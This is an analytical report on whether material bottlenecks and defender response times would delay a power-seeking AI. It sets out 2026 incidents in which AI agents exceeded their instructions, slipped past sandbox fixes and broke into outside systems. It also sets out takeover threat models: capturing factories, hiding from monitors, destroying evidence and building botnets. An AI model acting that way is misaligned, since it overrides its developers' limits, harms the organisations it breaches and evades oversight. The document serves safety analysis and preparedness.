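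All these models assume full automation from the start, so they leave out the time needed to develop capable robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, but nobody has yet shown this for the full range of factory and construction work. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it to the EA Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

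### Minerals, construction times and permits

Mineral shortages seem to cause only a small delay. Copper is one of the harder cases, because miners have already used up the richest ores. Binder estimates that miners in an economy ten times today's size would have to use ore containing about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now, and would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining makes up only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An AI that needs only a small share of today's industry would never have to rely on such poor ore.

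Oil is scarcer, and Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he expects that, at today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Construction time is more important, because a half-built factory produces nothing. In Binder's simplest model, capital yields new capital at a rate a per year, but each addition becomes useful only after a wait of τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies

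g = a · e^(−gτ)

Suppose capital yields its own value in new capital each year (a = 1). It doubles in about eight months if new capital can be used immediately, and in about 15 months if construction takes a year. If AI makes the capital ten times as productive, the doubling time falls to 25 days without a construction delay, but it is still almost five months with a one-year delay. More productive capital can't fully make up for slow construction, so the AI also has to build faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and some steps, such as the hardening of concrete, have a minimum duration.

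Binder's fastest estimates, with doubling times of four to eight months, assume that AI eliminates all permitting time. That might be reasonable if the government is in a hurry, but not if it distrusts the AI's plans. His estimates also leave out the years-long waiting lists for turbines and transformers, which he regards as queues rather than manufacturing time. This makes sense for estimating how fast an economy could grow in the long run, but a buyer who needs a transformer now still has to wait or pay someone ahead in the queue for their place.

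### How long expansions take now

Recent projects have been slower than the building in these models. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* reports that hundreds of planned data centres would each draw more than 300 megawatts, and that builders often complete such projects in two or three years. Electricity companies have never had to connect so much demand so quickly, and they depend on suppliers and a workforce accustomed to flat sales. If each round of building took two or three years, an AI would have time for only three to five rounds in a decade, though each round could far more than double capacity if someone paid for it.

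The supply of chips may be harder to expand than the supply of buildings. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) notes that a new chip factory takes years to build. It also reports that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had recently doubled about every 12 months, so output can grow quickly while existing factories have room for more production. Readers of Binder's first article argued that advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, and one cited memory chips as an example of a supply crunch. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that firms can offset long lead times by building more capacity at once. Neither side offered a detailed estimate for the chip industry. One reader suggested that the machines for printing the most advanced chips may be hard to multiply, while production of older kinds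 of chip is much easier to expand.

The recent American boom in factory building also shows that even a near-tripling of construction spending can take years to have much effect on total output. Annual spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024 and was still $219 billion in 2025. Yet manufacturing output, adjusted for inflation, grew only about 5% between 2022 and 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026). The boom is not a fair test of a robot economy, because the new buildings are a small addition to a large existing stock and still need human workers.

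Some products have grown much faster. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. Binder cites an Epoch AI analysis that found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature kinds of robot. These examples make a one-year doubling time credible for a product in high demand. They are weaker evidence about industry as a whole, because the makers of one fast-growing product can draw materials, workers and electricity away from other producers.

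An initial doubling time of one to three years therefore seems more reasonable than a few months for an AI that builds from its own small base. If it started with one ten-thousandth of the capacity it needs, it would take roughly 13 to 40 years to reach that capacity, less any time it saved by learning.

### Building a base or taking one over

An AI can avoid most of this wait by using capacity that already exists, as the one in the mail-order scenario does. If it gains control of a tenth of the capacity it needs, 3.3 doublings remain. If it gains control of half, one doubling remains, and if it gains control of all of it, none do. The delay then depends on how long it takes to gain control, and the doubling time hardly matters.

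Hiring suppliers is the simplest option, but they could refuse an order they found suspicious, and a large enough order would have to wait in the same queues as everyone else's. Theft works only for things the AI can operate remotely. Taking over a robot factory's software might give it a working production line, but a conventional factory is of little use without its staff.

Owners may also hand over control willingly. If AI management raises output, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, companies have a strong reason to let AI systems run their factories, and armies may let them run military equipment. An AI could then direct a large part of the economy without building or stealing anything. People doing the physical work could stop when they learned what the AI intended, but once robots did that work, owners would need some other way to regain control.

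Davidson and colleagues point out that large-scale industrial growth would involve mines, construction firms, energy producers and chip makers in many countries, so power would be spread among many owners. An AI that controlled one company would still have to buy from the others or take them over too. This is an obstacle to a sudden takeover, but a weaker one if many of the owners use copies of the same AI.

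The capacity an AI captures may also be the wrong kind. Binder finds that dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse would speed up the growth of an automated economy by a few months at most. Much of the existing stock is housing, shops and hospitals, and people still need most of the rest. An AI that wanted to build millions of robots would therefore gain less from seizing an average share of the economy than the formula suggests. Existing weapons, power stations and communication networks would, however, be useful as they are to an AI that wanted power over people.

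Capturing industrial capacity, unlike building it, also weakens the AI's opponents. Suppose an AI controls 10 units of capacity and its opponents control 90. To match them by building, it has to increase its capacity ninefold, which takes 3.2 doublings even if theirs doesn't grow. If it captures 40 of their units instead, each side has 50.

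## Measuring how quickly defenders detect and respond

While an AI builds factories or takes over existing ones, its opponents have time to react. Their response has five stages. They have to notice that something is wrong (detection), find out who or what is behind it (attribution) and agree on what to do (decision). Then they have to make a countermeasure, such as a software fix or a vaccine, and deploy it.

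Defenders can sometimes overlap these stages or skip one. A company can disconnect a server before it knows who broke into it, and a government can order vaccine doses before the trials end. Otherwise the times add up, so one slow stage can make the whole response slow even if the other four are fast.

In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly went beyond their instructions and entered other organisations' computers. These incidents provide some of the first data on how quickly people respond when an AI does this. Where they offer little evidence, the best substitutes are how quickly people respond to human hackers and epidemics, and how long they take to pass legislation.

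### Detection

Detection can be very fast when the AI runs on its developer's own computers. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to have access to. The company's monitoring system noticed about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began work three minutes after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But OpenAI then found similar cases that the system had not always flagged as seriously as it should have, so the 15-minute figure is the detection time for a case in which the monitoring worked.

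OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face had to detect them from the outside. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection closer to 11 July. Either way, detection took a few days at most. The attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

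Other organisations did not notice anything themselves. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, learned of this only when OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past agent runs.

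The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the agents themselves either. The AI developers found every case in internal reviews and told CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, which issued an advisory on 15 October.

The record for human intruders is longer. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders had been inside a network for a median of 11 days when the victim found out, compared with 416 days in 2011. The median was 10 days for victims who discovered the intruder themselves and 26 for those who heard from an outside party. Ransom demands lower the overall median, because victims who learn of the intrusion that way find out after about five days.

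Skilled intruders who want to stay hidden can go undetected for much longer. The hackers who tampered with software from the company SolarWinds first entered its systems in September 2019. The security company FireEye exposed them in December 2020, 15 months later.

### Attribution

When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but not which model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its investigators connected the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July, when they compared their findings with Hugging Face's. That was nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

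According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face did not publish a fuller reconstruction until 27 July, and it corrected its account of the role of third parties on 30 July.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first rejected its requests because they could not distinguish them from an attacker's, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Defenders who set up such a model in advance would avoid that interruption.

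Nine days is probably fast for an attack from an unknown source. OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents had done and was willing to share its findings. In the SolarWinds case, where the attackers had reason to deny involvement, the United States government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service four months after the attack was discovered. An AI running on computers that its developer did not control could be equally hard to identify.

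### Decision

Defenders may notice a warning sign and decide that it doesn't matter. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating in unexpected ways and reaching the internet without permission, almost eight weeks before the company contained them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline the same day. It made fixes over two days and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way past the restrictions.

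The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's summary of the incident says the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", while the full report says only that they could have. The essay argues that nobody should have dismissed such signs. That is reasonable, although OpenAI's staff did not know in May what the agents would do in July. Under either wording, much of the delay came after the first detection.

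The company began containing the agents on 20 July, within hours of recognising the danger, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

The response in September was faster, but deciding whether to stop the run still took the longest. A human reviewer was looking at the case within 18 minutes, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on Friday 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on the same day, hours after a separate disclosure about agents on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security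 concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies a start on 20 September. OpenAI may have paused only some of the training at first and widened the pause later, so the five days between the incident and the announcement are the longest the first decision could have taken.

The Medicare case shows how long notification can take when a decision passes between organisations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June and OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Those dates are 84 days apart, but the first is in American time and the second in Australian time. The access took place early on 19 June in Australian time, so the interval was 83 days.

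OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening. From access to shutdown, the case took 88 days:

- 54 days until OpenAI had recorded the incident;
- 29 more days until it told the Australian government;
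- 5 more days until the government took the portal offline.

A faster government response could have shortened the 88 days by at most five. Officials classed the incident as low impact and found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so they might act faster in an emergency. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

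### Software fixes

Programmers can often write a fix for a software flaw in hours or days. OpenAI did so on 5 and 6 July. During the 11-day pause in September, it had teams of agents search for more ways out of its restricted environments, and it repaired what they found. In both cases one company owned the computers and could install the fixes itself.

Most software runs on computers that belong to many owners, and each owner has to install security fixes. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. After a fix became available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the affected systems, and about 8% were still unrepaired after a year. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, taking a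 median of 32 days.

If organisations had kept patching at the rate implied by a 55-day half-life, about 1% of systems would have remained unpatched after a year, but the actual figure was 8%. The median is therefore a poor guide to how long the last systems take to patch, and an attacker may need only a few of those.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. Mandiant found that the average time from a flaw's fix to its first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. At the patching speed in Verizon's 2024 figures, well over 90% of systems would still be unpatched after five days. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked in 2023, attackers had used 97 before any fix existed. The security company VulnCheck found that 32% of the flaws it newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they were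 publicly disclosed.

These figures cover only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit, and they predate the most capable AI agents. The Indian advisory gives a more recent indication. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that in criminal campaigns using AI agents, the time to impact fell from a few days to a few hours. A defender who takes a week to install a fix would be too late to stop such an attack.

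A fix can also exist for months before it reaches users. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers corrected the error in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security risk. They released the corrected version only after OpenAI reported the danger, probably seven or eight months later.

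### Vaccines

COVID-19 shows how long a new biological countermeasure takes to develop and authorise in an emergency. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

Design took very little of this time. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's design two days after the virus's genome was published.

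| Step for the Moderna vaccine | Date reached | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the genome | 11 January 2020 | – |
| Final design | 13 January | 2 |
| First human dose | 16 March | 63 |
| Start of the large trial | 27 July | 133 |
| First result on effectiveness | 16 November | 112 |
| Emergency authorisation in the United States | 18 December | 32 |

The design took only two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had already learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine copies. Designing a vaccine for an unfamiliar kind of virus could take much longer.

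The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That is less than a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. The plan relies on preparing prototype vaccines, factories and trial sites before an outbreak. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which publishes annual progress reports on the mission, has repeatedly said that treatment development lags behind vaccine development.

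Preparation can cut the first steps to days. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025. A candidate vaccine already existed, and health workers began giving it to people in a trial four days later. But the trial tested an unproven vaccine on a small number of people, whereas the 100 Days Mission aims for a vaccine ready for a whole population.

Vaccinating that population takes longer still. Israel, which is small and had bought its doses early, gave half its people a first dose in about ten weeks. Half the world's population had not completed the initial course until about January 2022, more than a year after the first authorisation. By then, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received even one dose. Meeting the 100-day target would shorten development by up to 226 days but would not by itself speed up vaccination.

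Governments can act before the best countermeasure is ready by using measures that already exist, even if these are crude and costly. China quarantined the city of Wuhan 12 days after scientists published the coronavirus genome. Taking a server offline is a similar measure in cybersecurity.

### Legislation

A new law is usually the slowest countermeasure. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, including those behind today's AI agents, began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines began a year later, more than five years after the proposal.

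The technology changed in the meantime. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. If defenders need a law against a particular danger, the danger may have changed by the time the law applies.

Passing a law can take less than five years, because much of that time went into bargaining and giving companies time to adapt. The British government introduced its emergency Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Australia's plans fall between these two cases. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that after the Medicare incident the government intended to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. The government had been working on AI safety before the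 incident, so the law would take longer in total than those few months.

Officials can act much sooner if an existing law gives them the authority. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' information, Italy's data protection authority used legislation already in place to order a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data.

### How the stages combine

The table gives the range for each stage.

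| Stage | Fast example | Slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 minutes, for an agent on its developer's computers | 15 months, for the SolarWinds hackers |
| Attribution | Minutes, when a developer's own monitoring raises the alert | 4 months, for the SolarWinds hackers |
| Decision | Under 3 hours, to stop one training run | 2 years and 7 months, to agree on the EU AI Act |
| Making a countermeasure | 2 days, for OpenAI's fixes in July | 326 days, for the first COVID-19 vaccine |
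| Deploying it | Hours, to take a web portal offline | More than a year, to patch the last computers or vaccinate half the world |

Adding up either column would be misleading, because no single response consists only of the fastest or slowest examples. Response time depends largely on whether a countermeasure already exists and whether one organisation can order its use. OpenAI could stop its training run in under three hours because it needed no new technology and nobody else's permission. The response to COVID-19 required a new product and the cooperation of billions of people, and half the world was vaccinated about two years after the first known cases.

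The first countermeasure may also fail. OpenAI's fixes of 5 and 6 July kept the agents contained only until 8 July. CERT-In reports that attackers returned on a larger scale to organisations that had repaired their systems incompletely. If each round of response takes five days and each fix has an even chance of holding, defenders need two rounds on average, or ten days. If only one fix in five holds, they need 25 days on average. A persistent opponent can lengthen the average further by learning from each failed fix, so the time for a single round may be a large underestimate.

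Defenders can also improve from one incident to the next. OpenAI took weeks to act on the signs it saw in May, but only hours in September. This is encouraging, although the September incident was much smaller and came after the company had tightened its monitoring.

### Undetected cases and patient attackers

The known incidents are a biased sample because somebody had to detect them. Suppose 100 agents break into different organisations, and the victims discover half of the break-ins within a week and the other half after two years. Six months after the break-ins, the public record contains only the fast cases, and the longest detection time in it is at most one week.

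OpenAI's review of past activity has partly corrected this bias. The Straits Times reports that the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by late October. The review can cover months of past activity because OpenAI kept records of its agents' runs. It can't find incidents that left no record, or incidents at other developers that haven't looked for them. Outsiders also find some cases. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The report came within days, but OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt when Kahn wrote.

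Later reports also vary in how much detail they give about timing. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (December 2026) describes an autonomous agent that the AI company Perplexity blocked, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies, so the outcome at one target is weak evidence about how others would respond.

None of the published incidents involved an AI known to have a long-term plan to hide. OpenAI describes the models in the July attack as intent on solving a test. They pursued that goal at great length, but many of their actions stayed in logs that investigators could read afterwards. An AI that expected to be investigated might wait, act rarely and destroy the evidence.

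Tests of OpenAI's defences give mixed evidence about whether the company could detect agents that hide their activity. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. In its own tests during the September pause, the company found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while concealing their activity. That is reassuring about the methods its agents tried, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable AI could find in months of searching.

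The measured detection time depends on when the count starts, as a human attack on XZ Utils shows. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux computers rely on. After more than two years, the contributor was trusted to publish new versions and slipped in a hidden way to take control of computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed it in March 2024, about five weeks after the first tampered version appeared, while investigating why logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual. Counting from Jia Tan's first contribution, detection took well over two years. The choice of starting point would therefore greatly change how detection time compares with the time an AI needs to gain power.

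## Judging whether a delay is long enough to change the outcome

A delay protects people only if, after the first visible sign of the threat, the AI needs longer to reach the threshold than they need to respond, and they use that time. Suppose an AI's plan takes six years, and a supplier reports the first suspicious order at the end of the fourth, leaving two years. Defenders who need 18 months succeed if they start right away, but not if they spend the first year arguing about whether the order matters. Defenders who need three years fail even if they start immediately.

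### How much of the delay is left after the first sign

An industry that grows by doubling stays small for most of that growth. If an AI's industry doubles every year and starts at one ten-thousandth of the size the AI needs, it takes 13.3 years to reach that size. Opponents who notice it only when it reaches a tenth of that size have 3.3 years left, whether it started at a ten-thousandth or a millionth. Slower doubling would give them more time, with ten years left if each doubling took three years.

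A delay long enough for one countermeasure can be too short for another. Measured response times range from under three hours for stopping a training run to more than five years for passing a law with enforceable fines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Defenders who need a new law probably have to start work on it before any sign appears.

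### When a delay works like a cap

An AI that expects people to shut it down has to stay hidden until it is strong enough to resist, and every extra month gives them another chance to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of discovery is 5% each month and that discovery ends the plan. The probability that the AI is still hidden after n months is 0.95^n, which is 54% after one year. The industrial build-up in the example above takes 13.3 years, or 5.7 years if the AI learns quickly from its own production. The AI has about a 3% chance of staying hidden for 5.7 years and about a 0.03% chance of staying hidden for 13.3 years.

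The threshold stays reachable, but people almost certainly find the AI first, so the delay has nearly the same effect as a level ceiling.

That is true of a single attempt, but if 100 AIs independently tried the 5.7-year plan, there is about a 95% chance that at least one would stay hidden to the end. The result also depends heavily on the monthly chance of detection, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

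| Monthly chance of discovery | Hidden for 1 year | Hidden for 5.7 years | Hidden for 13.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 54% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1% throughout | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% in the first year, then halving every year | 54% | 30% | 30% |

The last row describes an AI that gets better at hiding. It faces most of its risk of discovery in the first two or three years, and extra delay after that adds little. It has roughly a 30% chance of never being discovered, however long its plan takes. The risk of discovery could instead rise over time, because a growing network of factories is harder to conceal than a few rented computers and defenders improve their monitoring.

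People may also discover the AI without stopping it. If they discover it at the 5% rate but stop it only one time in five, and it otherwise carries on as before, its monthly risk of being stopped is 1%, as in the second row. They may not even want to stop it. A reader in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful financial firms. Leaving it alone would make those firms money, so they would defend it even though they knew about it.

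The calculation doesn't apply to an AI that people willingly equip. A company that hands its factories over to an AI already knows where the AI is and what it controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) includes a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among its three examples of AI risk, but makes no claim about how likely it is. In such a case, the only thing hidden is what the AI would do if nobody could stop it any longer. Its purchases and growing responsibilities would look like ordinary business, so the first visible sign would have to come from testing its behaviour.

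### Bottlenecks that slow the defenders too

Shortages that slow an AI often also slow the people opposing it. Suppose an AI would need two years to reach the threshold and its opponents would need three years to respond. If a shortage doubles both times, the opponents are two years late instead of one. If it adds a year to both, they are still one year late. The opponents gain time only when a shortage delays the AI more than it delays them.

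A shortage can favour either side, depending on the input. Slow laboratory work may be worse for defenders, because a vaccine has to be safe as well as effective, while someone making a pathogen can skip safety trials. A shortage of chips slows the development of more powerful AI, but it also slows safety researchers, who need chips to run experiments on existing models. People own almost all factories and money at the outset, so the argument that bottlenecks protect people is strongest for industrial capacity, provided that people don't hand it over to AI.

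Research on *alignment*, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a further bottleneck because it needs AI models worth studying. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment in those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay is worth much more once models are realistic subjects for study. Other preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't need advanced models, so an early delay would not be entirely wasted.

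### Routes that need few experiments or machines

An AI with several routes to power can take the quickest one. If building its own industry would take 13.3 years, laboratory work two years and attacks on computers eight months, the delay is eight months, and lengthening the other two routes doesn't change it.

Attacks on computers need little equipment because the attacker uses other people's. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months of his September essay, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). These agents would be about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no calculation for this or for the timeline. Damage on that scale would be less than 1% of a year's world output and would fall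 well short of control over people. A botnet could still help an AI towards the threshold, because it would supply computing power outside the developer's control and could disrupt the communications that people need to organise a response.

Persuasion needs even less equipment. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues cited studies that found language models to be about as persuasive as people, and a model can talk to millions of people at once. Persuasion can still be slow, because elections come on fixed dates and officials may take years to trust an adviser with important decisions. It also tends to leave witnesses. But none of these obstacles comes from a shortage of laboratories or factories. A critic who relies on those shortages has to show separately that persuasion and attacks on computers would not be enough to get an AI to the threshold.

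### Bostrom's takeoff speeds

Bostrom uses the word *takeoff* for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. As *Superintelligence 6* explains, he models the speed with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how much effort a given improvement takes. A bottleneck raises recalcitrance. If effort rises tenfold while a shortage of experiments makes each improvement five times as hard, progress is only twice as fast.

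Bostrom expects people to have almost no time to deliberate in a fast takeoff, so the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. A moderate takeoff would leave time for emergency measures, but perhaps not for understanding what is happening. A slow takeoff would leave time to train experts and build new institutions.

He also infers from the length of the takeoff how likely one project is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the takeoff lasts days, a rival a few months behind will not have begun its own when the leader finishes, so the leader probably faces no competitor of similar strength. If it lasts decades, several projects are likely to advance at the same time. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

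*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies the fast takeoff as Bostrom's main argument for expecting a decisive advantage, because it leaves existing institutions effectively no time to check the AI's growth. Evidence for bottlenecks therefore directly weakens that argument. A reader in *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff was weak because developers would probably have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or letting the system read the whole internet, before AI reached human level. The reader also saw no reason to expect a single project to grow until it rivalled the rest of the world in producing what it needed. AI companies now use AI to build its successors, so the effort going into improvement is growing faster than it was when the reader wrote, but the objection about a single project still stands.

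The philosophers Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff of months fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also suggest two end points for a takeoff: an AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, and a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Bottlenecks can put years between the two. An AI might become far more intelligent than people within months but then need several years to acquire machines, so its takeoff would be fast by the first measure and slow by the second. Defenders have until the AI acquires the means to overcome them, which may happen before it does most of the world's work.

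### Rivals that catch up during the delay

The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast power grows. Suppose a rival is seven months behind. If power doubles every month, the leader has 128 times as much as the rival. If it doubles every year, the leader has about 1.5 times as much, and if it doubles every six years, only 7% more. A bottleneck that slows growth can therefore prevent a decisive strategic advantage even if the rival stays seven months behind.

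One measure of this gap is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article from December 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. If a shortage of factories held the leading AI back for several years, other developers would very probably reach its present level of intelligence in that time.

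These lags measure model quality, which is only part of power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that a country can close the capability gap without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. Someone who downloads a model as good as the leader's still doesn't have the leader's data centres or factories. Catching up also depends partly on the leader, because rivals can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*. The lag may grow if the leader stops releasing its best work.

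Whether catching up helps people depends on whom the second AI serves. A trustworthy AI a few months behind could help defend them, but a hostile one could use a delay in the first AI's plan to reach the threshold itself. Even if several AIs kept one another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, people could still end up without control.

A delay of years does not rule out a decisive advantage if no rival is close behind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner grants that many frictions could slow progress, but still expects superintelligence to leave militaries without it hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". His forecast is more plausible for a country with no comparable AI than for one seven months behind.

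### Adapting before a capability spreads

The lag between the best models and widely available ones also gives society time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. Her examples include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and building AI hacking skills into defensive software before attackers have them. She says that she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and that these examples only illustrate the kind of work she means.

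The buffer exists because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly after the first developer reaches it. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million four years later. A leak can make the buffer much shorter. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

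Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wider release of a capability for a limited time, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so preparation starts sooner.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation measures into three kinds by when they take effect. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, *defence* stops the attempt from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, these could be better detection of intruders, AI tools that block them, and spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs.

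Avoidance includes limiting an AI system's access to the resources it needs, so society can use a delay to tighten the bottlenecks that caused it. For instance, commercial laboratories could add weeks to the mail-order plan, or stop it, by checking orders and customers.

Other researchers put more weight on restricting the AI itself. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on access to some capabilities will probably become increasingly necessary as systems grow more capable. Anderljung also co-wrote Bernardi's paper, which presents adaptation as a complement to such limits. Toner was criticizing a stronger proposal, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding models and building in safeguards.

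Physical bottlenecks affect how well such restrictions work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons to some extent, at enormous cost, because the weapons require enriched uranium. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed shrinking until anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under scrutiny, since soil contains traces of it. She thinks AI is more like this case, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today often runs on a high-end laptop a couple of years later.

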